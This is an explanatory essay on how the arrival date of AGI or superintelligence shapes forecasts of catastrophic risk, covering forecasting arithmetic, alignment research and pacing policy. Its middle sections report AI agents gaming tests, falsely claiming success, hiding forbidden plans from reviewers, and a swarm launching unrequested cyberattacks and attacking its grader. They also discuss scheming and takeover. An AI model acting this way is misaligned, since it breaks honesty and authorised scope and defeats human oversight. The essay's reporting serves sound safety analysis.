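Two people who agree about the danger at every date can still give different answers to a "by" question if they disagree about when AGI will arrive. The median risks from Lifland's readers were 87%, 75% and 65% for the first three periods. Combined with Lifland's timeline, these give a 68% risk for AGI by 2040. Swapping the chances of AGI arriving in the late 2020s and the 2030s, so that the earlier period has 28% and the later one 8%, would raise the risk to 73%. The same problem affects the Samotsvety and tournament forecasts that assumed AGI by 2070. A participant who expected AGI in the 2030s and one who expected it in the 2060s were in effect forecasting for different decades.

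### AGI or superintelligence

The answer also depends on whether the question starts from AGI or from superintelligence. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked on Metaculus how long after weak AGI superintelligence would arrive. "Weak AGI" here means a single system that can pass a Turing test, do well on tests of school mathematics and language understanding, and learn an old video game.

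In casens' Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), the median forecast for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence fell from 42 months in November 2024 to 30 months by July 2025 and 28.7 months that November. Forecasters were very unsure, though. In July, they gave a 25% chance that the gap would be under about eight months and a 25% chance that it would be over ten years, including a 12% chance that it would be over fifty.

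Other estimates depend on what counts as superintelligence. In the scenario *AI 2027*, superhuman coding and ASI arrive within months of each other. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a median of four years between AGI and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. His median is ten years both for AI that could achieve a century of technological progress in one year and for the point at which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

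To see how much the starting point matters, suppose AGI is harmless and ASI has a 40% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrives. The chance that ASI follows weak AGI within five years is between 50% and 75%, based on July 2025 figures from Metaculus. If that chance is 60%, the risk in the five years after AGI is 60% of 40%, or 24%. The chance that the more powerful kind of superintelligence follows within five years is between 25% and 50%, based on Alexander's figures. If that chance is 40%, the risk is 16%.

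The gap between AGI and ASI also matters when the risk depends on the year ASI arrives. McAleese's straight-line estimate gives a 42% risk if ASI arrives in 2030, but 32% if AGI arrives in 2030 and ASI follows ten years later.

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study may expect centuries to pass between AI surpassing human performance and AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future. They gave a 90% chance that AI will surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Because they already expected this, assuming it would raise their 0.12% risk to 0.13% at most. But their median date for AI becoming the main force was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. If the institute had instead asked them to assume that this happens by 2100, which they thought unlikely, their answers might have been much higher.

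Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also depend on how the question defines it. In one 2026 snapshot of Metaculus, the median forecast was September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for a more demanding version. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047 for AI that can do all tasks and 2116 for AI that can fully automate all occupations. Human-level AI by 2050 would be slightly more likely than not under the first wording, but unlikely under the second.

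### Extinction or something broader

Probabilities are higher when the question includes outcomes other than extinction. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can't stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, for example by AIs that serve an abhorrent regime. That adds 24 percentage points (30% of the remaining 80%), for a total of 44%.

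Even large disasters can fall far short of extinction. Metaculus (2022) lists a 26% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the population by 95% or more. A 95% fall today would leave around 400 million people, while the tournament's threshold for extinction was 5,000 people.

Some definitions also require people to die quickly. In the tournament, a "catastrophe" had to kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history would qualify, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20%, but over decades. An AI disaster that took decades might not count either.

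Existential catastrophe is harder to define in a way that anyone could check. The institute's study of the worried and sceptical groups counted extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year for a million years. Greenblatt objected that this covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI. He thinks that after a typical takeover the AIs would keep some humans alive and run a rapidly growing economy, so output would be too high for the definition to apply. Jhrosenberg, one of the study's organisers, replied in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the team had struggled to find satisfactory tests for a permanent dystopia or for the loss of humanity's long-term potential. The worried group's 20% may therefore leave out much of what its members fear, unless they had a looser definition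 in mind when they answered.

The choice of outcome also changes how much the arrival date seems to matter. Lifland puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 60% if superintelligence arrives in the late 2020s and 45% if it arrives after 2060. If one in four such catastrophes involves extinction, whatever the arrival date, the risk of extinction is 15% for the earlier arrival and about 11% for the later one. The later arrival still lowers the risk by a quarter, but the difference is about four percentage points instead of fifteen.

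### Why Metaculus can show both 2% and 50%

The 2% on Metaculus is for extinction within five years of AGI, and the 50% is for existential catastrophe if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029. The source of the 50% is uncertain, but an October 2025 snapshot of the page for casens's question lists answers of 53% for AGI before 2025, 40% for 2025 to 2029 and 29% for the 2030s, alongside a count of 104 forecasters. These seem to be the community's figures, which makes their decline with later arrival better evidence than it was when their source was unknown.

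A gap between 40% and 2% remains. If Greenblatt's guess about takeovers holds for existential catastrophes in general, a 40% risk of existential catastrophe implies a 10% risk of extinction. The five-year limit lowers this further, since ASI might arrive more than five years after AGI, and extinction might take even longer. If there is a 60% chance that ASI arrives in time, the risk falls to 6%. If a third of those extinctions were complete within the five years, it would fall to 2%.

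That calculation shows that the two figures can be consistent, but Metaculus forecasters may not have reasoned this way. They also gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Most of them presumably expect AGI well before then, so this question covers far more than five years after AGI, yet their answer was just as low. The time limit therefore probably explains less of the gap than the calculation suggests.

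Forecasters also thought mass death short of extinction was unlikely. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024), 28 people together gave a 3% chance that the population would be below five billion. If that figure leaves out extinction, adding the 1% that Metaculus then showed for extinction brings it to about 4%. A forecaster could accept these figures and still give a 40% risk of existential catastrophe, but only if they expected most such catastrophes to leave most people alive or to kill them more than five years after AGI.

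The difference in wording is enough to make the two numbers compatible, but it probably isn't the only reason they differ. Different people may have answered the two questions. In October 2024, the median answer to will_aldred's question about extinction was 1% but the mean was 13.2%, so a minority must have given very high forecasts. If such forecasters were more common among the 104 people who answered the question about arrival dates, that question's median would be higher even if the wording were identical.

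### Giving a year instead of a total

Forecasters can also report these forecasts as dates. Colbourn (2022), in *AGI x-risk timelines*, proposed that they lead with the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the year by which it has a 50% chance. He argued that people should treat the 10% year as the deadline for being prepared because the whole world is at stake. He wrote that if astronomers thought there was a 10% chance of aliens landing within fifteen years, humanity would be doing far more than it was doing about AI.

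The 10% in this proposal is the chance of arrival, so Colbourn also wanted forecasters to give the probability of doom if AGI arrives in that year. He noted that this number can't be taken from surveys of overall risk, because they average over later arrival dates that respondents may consider safer. In a comment he suggested giving a risk for every year, which would give all of r(t).

Forecasters can also report the year by which the risk itself reaches 10%. In Lifland's forecast, if arrivals are spread evenly within each period, the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 10% in about 2030 and 50% in about 2050. The chance that an AGI that will lead to catastrophe has arrived passes 10% in about 2033. A total risk of 50% doesn't show that the first 10 percentage points accumulate this early.

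Asking when the risk reaches 10% would also separate the worried and sceptical groups more clearly than their thousand-year totals of 40% and 30%. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly, their estimate would reach 10% after about three centuries. The worried group's would reach 10% this century, since that group put existential catastrophe alone at 20% by 2100.

Several readers objected to Colbourn's numbers. He first wrote that most people in AI alignment would put the risk given AGI above 50%. After Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, told him this was wrong, he changed it to 30%, the median from a survey of people working on AI risk. Stefan Schubert disputed Colbourn's claim of a growing consensus that AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Colbourn had relied on an estimate of more than 10% within fourteen years, and Schubert replied that one person's estimate for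 a longer period didn't show that experts agreed. Another commenter cited a 2019 survey in which the estimate was around 8% by 2032.

When Colbourn updated the proposal in *AI Risk timelines* (2026), he wrote that the 10% year had arrived and called for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI. He based this on the lower end of the 80% range in a combined forecast from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi. One reader objected that some of those forecasts used weak tests of AGI, which a company could pass by training a model on the test tasks, and that passing them wouldn't make a system dangerous. Colbourn agreed that he had left out a step and added that AGI would automate AI research and quickly lead to ASI. The reader replied that the tests didn't measure the ability to automate AI research either, and that forecasting it directly would be better.

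Another reader put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at less than one in 10,000. Disagreement this wide is a particular problem for a 10% date, which depends on the early tail of a forecast. A few confident people or a loose definition can move that date by years.

The choice of 10% is also arbitrary. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years is reason to worry about AI safety. A lower threshold would be reached in an earlier year, and some forecasters' estimates would never reach a higher one. Even with a 10% threshold, a superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction by 2200 at 3% could not name a year before 2200.

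## Why would earlier arrival raise the risk?

The forecasts' end dates explain only part of why the risk falls when superintelligence arrives later. People who think early arrival really would be more dangerous mostly argue that researchers, companies and governments would not be ready for it.

### Less time for alignment research

No one yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably do what its developers intend. If finding out takes a certain amount of work, an earlier arrival leaves more of that work undone. McAleese's straight line lowers the risk by one percentage point for each year that superintelligence arrives later. But how much an extra year lowers the risk probably depends on which models researchers can study, how many people do the work, and whether AI can do it for them.

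Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks alignment research depends heavily on access to capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so on this view a year gained now is worth far more than a year gained in 2023. The risk from a superintelligence arriving on a given date could also depend on how long researchers had spent with models nearly as capable.

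AI could also make up for having fewer years to prepare by doing safety research itself. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, imagined that the first AI able to match a top researcher would do the equivalent of 100 years of human safety research in less than a year. If he is right about the speed, ten more years of human work beforehand would add little, except by making sure that this first AI could be trusted.

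The best evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small, publicly available models. The faults included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Five copies of Claude worked on each fault in parallel. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score on three to five public tests.

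Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Their methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

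Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours devising methods for the same tests. On average, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result still suggests that the number of human researchers is becoming less of a limit on this kind of work.

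A second experiment came closer to the situation that matters for superintelligence, in which a weaker AI has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Nobody has yet shown that the method works when the stronger model is far more capable.

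In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that AI can speed up the most important part of the work so easily. They argue that even AI systems with no hidden motives could produce a convincing but wrong assessment that a superintelligence is safe. Researchers can't safely test a superintelligence by giving it the chance to cause serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and people often misjudge how much such evidence proves. An AI that learns from human approval will also tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers don't notice.

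Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous AI 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss it once in a thousand cases. If a single shared flaw causes every miss, all three miss it once in ten cases. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to share more flaws than human researchers do, because copies of a model have the same training.

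Human researchers make such errors too. In most sciences later experiments expose them, but in alignment that experiment might be the release of a dangerous system.

The August study doesn't settle this disagreement, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that existing tests can measure. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, since harder faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and experiments to study them would take much longer. Automation probably makes calendar time less important for faults that researchers can test for, but time remains important for judgements that people have to check themselves.

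### Arrival with today's methods

A superintelligence that arrived in 2027 or 2028 would probably come from methods close to those in use now. In January 2025, Hobbhahn asked what a company should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. He assumed that the company would have improved versions of existing safety tools but no major breakthroughs, and that no single tool would give enough confidence.

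Current models still cheat and lie about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 figures from the models' own developers showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

AI agents sometimes cheat even when doing safety research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by AI agents, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but a few agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways to let a weak model train a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, but also found ways to raise their score without doing the task properly, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass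 Humans in Alignment Research* (2026).

In the most serious failure of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task, according to Amodei. The incident is named after one target, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm also tried to hack the program that graded its work. Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but he says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

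Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be far from extinction. On this argument, early arrival matters because capability could grow faster than developers can correct their models' behaviour, in which case a fault that causes only economic damage today could later be fatal.

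Companies can fix faults once they know about them, which is one reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues reduced ten faults, including cheating of the kind seen in the coding tests. The 45% figure also comes from tasks that can't be completed honestly. A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* broadly liked Hobbhahn's plan but thought its pessimism was unwarranted. Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The evidence of 2026 reveals little about scheming, since an agent that fakes a test result may only be taking a shortcut.

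However, Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some faults may also be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. Hobbhahn's minimum conditions for avoiding disaster are demanding too. The company must protect its model from theft, and the first AI to greatly speed up research must not be scheming successfully. If AGI arrived while companies were still finding out what their agents do unsupervised, they would have little basis for claiming that the second condition was met.

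### Less time for laws, audits and treaties

Safety methods reduce the risk only if developers use them, and governments may have to require this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described political institutions as slow and wrote that AI models had gone in four years from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A law that takes several years to pass and enforce could take effect after the systems it was meant to govern have arrived.

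In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei set out what he called an early outline of possible legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess the risks of new models, have outsiders test them, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. It would also limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI, and let the government block training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. If superintelligence arrived in early 2028, Congress would have had little more than a year to pass such a law and have an agency enforcing it.

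An agreement between the United States and China would take more work, because neither country trusts the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group for which Lifland writes. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing chips, and move them to data centres that each side could audit. Controlling new chips may be the easiest step, since only a few companies design them and a few factories make them.

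| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators inside companies | Anthropic has started working with them and OpenAI has promised to | A law that covers every leading developer |
| A wait before a new model can help build the next one | Anthropic is trying 14 days | The 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to require |
| Government power to block dangerous training | Proposed | A law and a reliable way to judge the danger |
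| US–China limits on AI development | The White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents | Joint control of chips and audited data centres |

Governments and companies may move faster when they are alarmed. Anthropic had independent evaluators at work less than three months after Amodei first promised them, and the White House had called for similar steps across the industry. Another commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan assumes governments stay out, and so neglects work that could make them more likely to act well. But companies can admit evaluators without slowing down. Limits on development burden them far more, and progress on such limits has been slower.

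More time for lawmaking also doesn't guarantee good laws. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposal, the AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that nobody would be aligning the officials who control the off switch. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors.

Even a well-meaning regulator would struggle to decide when to use its powers. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks contested decisions are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He would still rather give governments these powers than trust the companies. A few extra years would help regulators most if researchers spent them learning how to measure the danger.

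### Narrow leads

Suppose a company finds signs that its most advanced model is scheming. It can pause development to investigate, but if a less careful rival is three months behind, a four-month investigation may let the rival build the dangerous system first. The company's lead limits how long it can pause before the rival overtakes it.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

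The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for roughly this situation. The plan assumes that a responsible company is in the lead, that a rival will overtake it within one to twelve months, and that its leaders are willing to give up several months for safety. The company improves its AI until the AI can automate both AI research and safety research. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy enough to take over the work. Pausing sooner would be safer at first, but weaker models would get less safety research done during the pause.

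The roadmap describes AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome even if a responsible company is in the lead. This is a rough judgement, and the roadmap's disclaimer calls the document a very rough draft. But the roadmap also predicts that real companies will behave less sensibly than it recommends.

Companies have shown they will delay or pause training for weeks. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. OpenAI had earlier paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. These pauses are short even compared with the narrow leads Amodei describes. The same article quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supporting the direction of Amodei's September proposal. Google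 nevertheless released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker reports.

Narrow leads are a better reason to fear racing than to fear early arrival, because rivals could be just as close in 2045 as in 2028 if they all kept working. The arrival date matters mainly because countries need time to negotiate limits that would let every developer slow down at once. Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety through a "race to the top", in which companies copy a rival's good practices because job candidates and customers prefer them. That may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but rivals would have to sacrifice much more to copy a company that gives up its lead for several months.

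### Fewer warnings

People often act on a danger only after it has caused visible harm. If many years pass between the first AI agents that can cause trouble and the first that could take over, developers and governments have time to see several warning shots and respond to each. If superintelligence arrives early, they may see only one or two.

An obvious reply is that the warnings already came in 2026. Amodei called for slower progress because of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the growing use of AI to build its successors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk backed his call in September. A month earlier, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk that its models would go off the rails from "very low" to "low". If warning shots are supposed to produce reactions like these, an arrival in 2028 would no longer come without warning.

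But the response has been small so far. After the incident, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using its newest models to improve later ones. Amodei admits that people can easily dismiss the incident because the damage was minimal and it looks like one company's failure. A disaster that killed people might produce a stronger response, but nobody could count on it being both serious enough to change policy and mild enough to recover from.

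Warnings also come only from failures people notice. Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistaken safety assessments that look sound to everyone who checks them. These mistakes would cause no accident until someone relied on the assessments, and a long series of hacking incidents would do little to expose them.

The time left after a warning probably matters more than the number of warnings. Amodei fears that a swarm like the one at OpenAI could become far more destructive within six to twelve months. If the same incident had happened ten years before AI became that dangerous, researchers could have studied it, tried remedies and seen which failed.

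### The 2026 argument over slowing down

In his September essay, Amodei made the best-known case that a fairly short delay would lower the risk. He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. This implies a much steeper fall in risk than McAleese's line, on which a two-year delay would lower the risk by only two percentage points. Amodei gave no figures for the risk with and without the delay, so his claim can't be plotted on a risk curve.

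He proposed that companies keep training models but take long enough to align and test them. Other uses he saw for the time included better operations and research into what happens inside the models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In his November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first.

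Amodei's November proposals may fall well short of the delay he asked for in September. The main one with a definite length is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control. Lifland added this wait to a model of AI progress, assuming that it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. In the model, it delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

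Anthropic's own measures produce shorter delays in Lifland's model. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they leave out the possibility that a regulator would lengthen the wait substantially, which Amodei's proposal would allow.

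Even a delay of the year or two that Amodei wanted would be hard for the United States to undertake alone. If American companies are at most about a year ahead of China's, a delay that long would erase their lead. Amodei proposes seeking China's cooperation while restricting its access to advanced chips, which might lengthen the lead. If neither worked, American companies could have to choose between safety work and staying ahead.

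Lifland agrees that slowing down would help but thinks a year or two is too little. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the government tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race, he would want American companies to resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

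Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects pacing altogether. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog at 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 would still leave the car heading for the edge, so the driver has to stop. He concluded from the November essay that Amodei was offering to slow only to 85. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, so a 14-day wait for each would add twelve weeks in total.

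Le Pogam and others object to the speed limit for the opposite reason. They worry less about the speed of AI than about the power the limit would give regulators and established companies. Earlier, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics objected to a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. They said the letter focused on hypothetical threats and left out the misuse of existing AI. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely has little reason to support a delay, even if it would halve that risk.

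Amodei, Lifland and Häggström all think that moving too fast is dangerous, but disagree about how much each extra year would improve safety. Amodei is optimistic about what researchers can learn from current models. Lifland's view fits better with the evidence so far from alignment research. The August study shows rapid progress on faults that tests can detect, but nobody has shown similar progress on judging whether a superintelligence is safe.

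### Delays of years and delays of decades

A year or two could help a lot where people already know roughly what to do. Claude needed only days to find ways of reducing faults that can be tested for reliably. With another year, companies could apply such methods to their largest models and check whether the improvements last. Congress could pass a law on evaluators and testing in that time, if it wanted to. A short delay would be especially valuable just after a warning shot, when developers have a new failure to study and politicians are paying attention.

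Reaching high confidence that a superintelligence is aligned could take much longer. Bowkis and colleagues mention an example from the history of physics. Nineteenth-century scientists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. An experiment in 1887 failed to detect it, but Einstein's theory of special relativity, which did not need the ether, came only in 1905. Unlike those physicists, alignment researchers may not be able to repeat their experiments safely. AI can shorten the process only if people have good reason to trust its conclusions.

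Some alternatives would need an intermediate delay. The AI 2040 roadmap includes a very tentative guess that, with powerful AI and an enormous effort, scientists could emulate a human brain on a computer within three to five years. These emulated minds could then check AI research at the speed of AI. A lead of a few months would leave almost no chance of finishing such a project.

The timing of a treaty is harder to predict. If both were frightened enough, the United States and China could agree within two years to audit each other's data centres, but they could also fail to agree in thirty. The problem of narrow leads depends far more on such an agreement than on when superintelligence arrives.

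If most of the benefit of waiting comes from short delays, the risk should fall steeply over the first few years and then level off. If it comes from slow research and diplomacy, the risk should keep falling for decades. The answers from Lifland's readers in 2022 partly fit both patterns. Their median risk estimate falls by about three percentage points a year from the first period to the second, and then by a little over one point a year until the middle of the century, measured between the midpoints of the periods.

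## Could later arrival be just as dangerous, or more so?

Later arrival of superintelligence might not make humanity safer, for two reasons. Something other than AI could destroy humanity in the meantime, so the total risk could rise even if AI became safer every year. Or AI could be more dangerous when it arrived, for example because many more groups could build it. Only the second would make r(t), the risk for a given arrival date, rise as that date gets later.

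### Other dangers during the wait

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese compares his straight-line estimate, in which the risk from AI falls by one percentage point a year, with the dangers that a delay would bring. Following Nick Bostrom, he uses "state risks" for dangers that build up each year and "step risks" for dangers that come with a transition, such as the creation of the first ASI.

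A delay gives researchers time to make the step to ASI safer, but it also prolongs humanity's exposure to the state risks. And humanity might have to take other dangerous steps, such as developing advanced synthetic biology or nanotechnology, without an aligned ASI to help.

McAleese guessed the figures for AI and took the rest from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They all concern existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone.

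| Danger | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ASI, if it had arrived in 2022 | 50% | McAleese's guess |
| Yearly fall in the risk from ASI | 1 percentage point | McAleese's guess |
| All natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 a century | Ord |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 a century | Ord |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 a century | Ord |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 a century | Ord |
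| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 a century | Ord |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 this century | Ord |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 this century | Ord |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 this century | Ord |

The state risks, from natural dangers to environmental damage, add up to about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year. By McAleese's estimates, a year of alignment research removes about 300 times as much risk. He concludes that if state risks were the only other danger, people could delay ASI for a thousand years without much risk building up.

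The last three rows are step risks from new technologies, and they are far larger. If they are independent, they combine to about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is about 0.08% a year, only a twelfth of the risk McAleese thinks a year of alignment research removes.

But step risks probably won't be spread evenly. If the whole 8% fell within five years, perhaps because engineered viruses suddenly became easy to make, waiting through those years would add more than one and a half percentage points of risk a year. Having an aligned ASI beforehand would then be very valuable. McAleese considers this argument for building ASI first, but replies that hurrying leaves less time for alignment. On his numbers, bringing ASI forward by ten years would add ten points of AI risk to avoid at most eight points of other risk. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed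 up protective ones, a policy called differential technological development, though he admits the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve.

McAleese chose 50% because it lies between Ord's 10%, which assumes a serious effort to make AI safe, and the 90% or more that he thought possible with no alignment work. Assuming that alignment research lowers the risk by one point a year amounts to guessing that alignment takes about fifty years to solve. He argues that such rough guesses are good enough because the dangers differ by several orders of magnitude. This is true of the state risks, since even a reduction of a tenth of a point a year would be about thirty times the 0.003%. But that reduction would be barely more than the 0.08% from new technologies, so the comparison with them depends on a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

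### When waiting stops paying

Delay lowers the total risk as long as the risk from AI falls by more each year than the other dangers add. In McAleese's straight-line model, this holds for the full fifty years. But he expects diminishing returns to eventually make further delay harmful.

Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50% and shrinks by 2% of itself each year. It falls by one percentage point in the first year, as on McAleese's line, and by slightly less each year after that. After t years, the risk is falling at a rate of 1% × e^(−0.02t) a year. If other dangers add 0.08% a year, waiting lowers the total risk for about 126 years and raises it after that. If they add 0.5% a year, waiting starts to raise the total risk after about 35 years. But 0.5% a year comes to about 39% a century, so the shorter wait would make sense only to people who think other dangers are far greater than Ord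 does.

This calculation slightly overstates the importance of other dangers, because a plague in 2050 deprives humanity of its future only if ASI would not have destroyed that future anyway. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) avoids this problem by multiplying the chance of surviving until ASI arrives by the chance that its arrival goes well. In this model, waiting is better as long as the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a good arrival is greater than the yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

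If building ASI now carries a 50% risk of extinction, that risk shrinks at a constant rate c, and other dangers cause extinction at a constant rate b, then total risk is lowest when ASI is built once the risk from AI has fallen to b/(b + c). With b at 0.08% a year and c at 2% a year, this is a risk of 3.8%, which takes about 128 years to reach. The total risk, including other dangers during the wait, is then 13%. With b at 0.5% a year, the wait is about 46 years, the risk from AI is 20%, and the total risk is 36%.

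Binder also concluded that if other dangers never fall below some minimum, humanity should eventually build ASI no matter how risky it is, because waiting forever means certain extinction. Another of Binder's conclusions was that a government that cares mainly about its own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity. Suppose the risk from AI shrinks by 10% a year and background dangers are 0.1% a year. Humanity should then wait until the risk from AI is about 1%, but a government that sees a 1% chance each year of its own destruction would go ahead at about 9%. Binder therefore worried that publishing a safety technique could raise the risk of extinction, by making ASI just safe enough for such a government to build.

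The rule also assumes that an aligned ASI would end all other dangers. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, questions this because aligned AI might be unable to remove some dangers or might speed up the invention of new ones, such as more advanced bioengineering. If it removed only half of a 0.5% yearly risk, each year of delay would add half as much avoidable risk. By the simpler calculation, waiting would then be worthwhile for about 69 years instead of 35.

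Other dangers may grow while people wait, particularly if AI stops just short of superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks if the death rate changes sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, it's more likely to rise than to fall. Specialised AI could help people make new biological weapons or drone swarms, while new medicines would need years of trials. A pause at that stage could therefore be more dangerous than a pause of the same length today, although researchers might learn more from it.

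Finally, the rule assumes that delay makes AI safer. If changes in computing power, the number of developers or politics make AI more dangerous over time, the risk may fall more slowly than it would from alignment research alone, or even rise.

### Hardware overhang and the speed of takeoff

A hardware overhang is a build-up of cheap, powerful computing hardware that developers could use for AI but haven't yet. If governments halted the training of advanced AI for four years while the available computing power doubled every year, developers would have sixteen times as much at the end of the halt as at the start. AI could then advance in months through stages that would otherwise have taken years. Bostrom adds that people would not have had the chance to live with weaker systems and adapt to them.

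On McAleese's line, four years of alignment research remove four percentage points of risk, so the overhang would have to add more than four points to make such a halt a mistake. A smaller increase would only reduce the halt's benefit. Neither McAleese nor Bostrom estimates how much risk the overhang would add.

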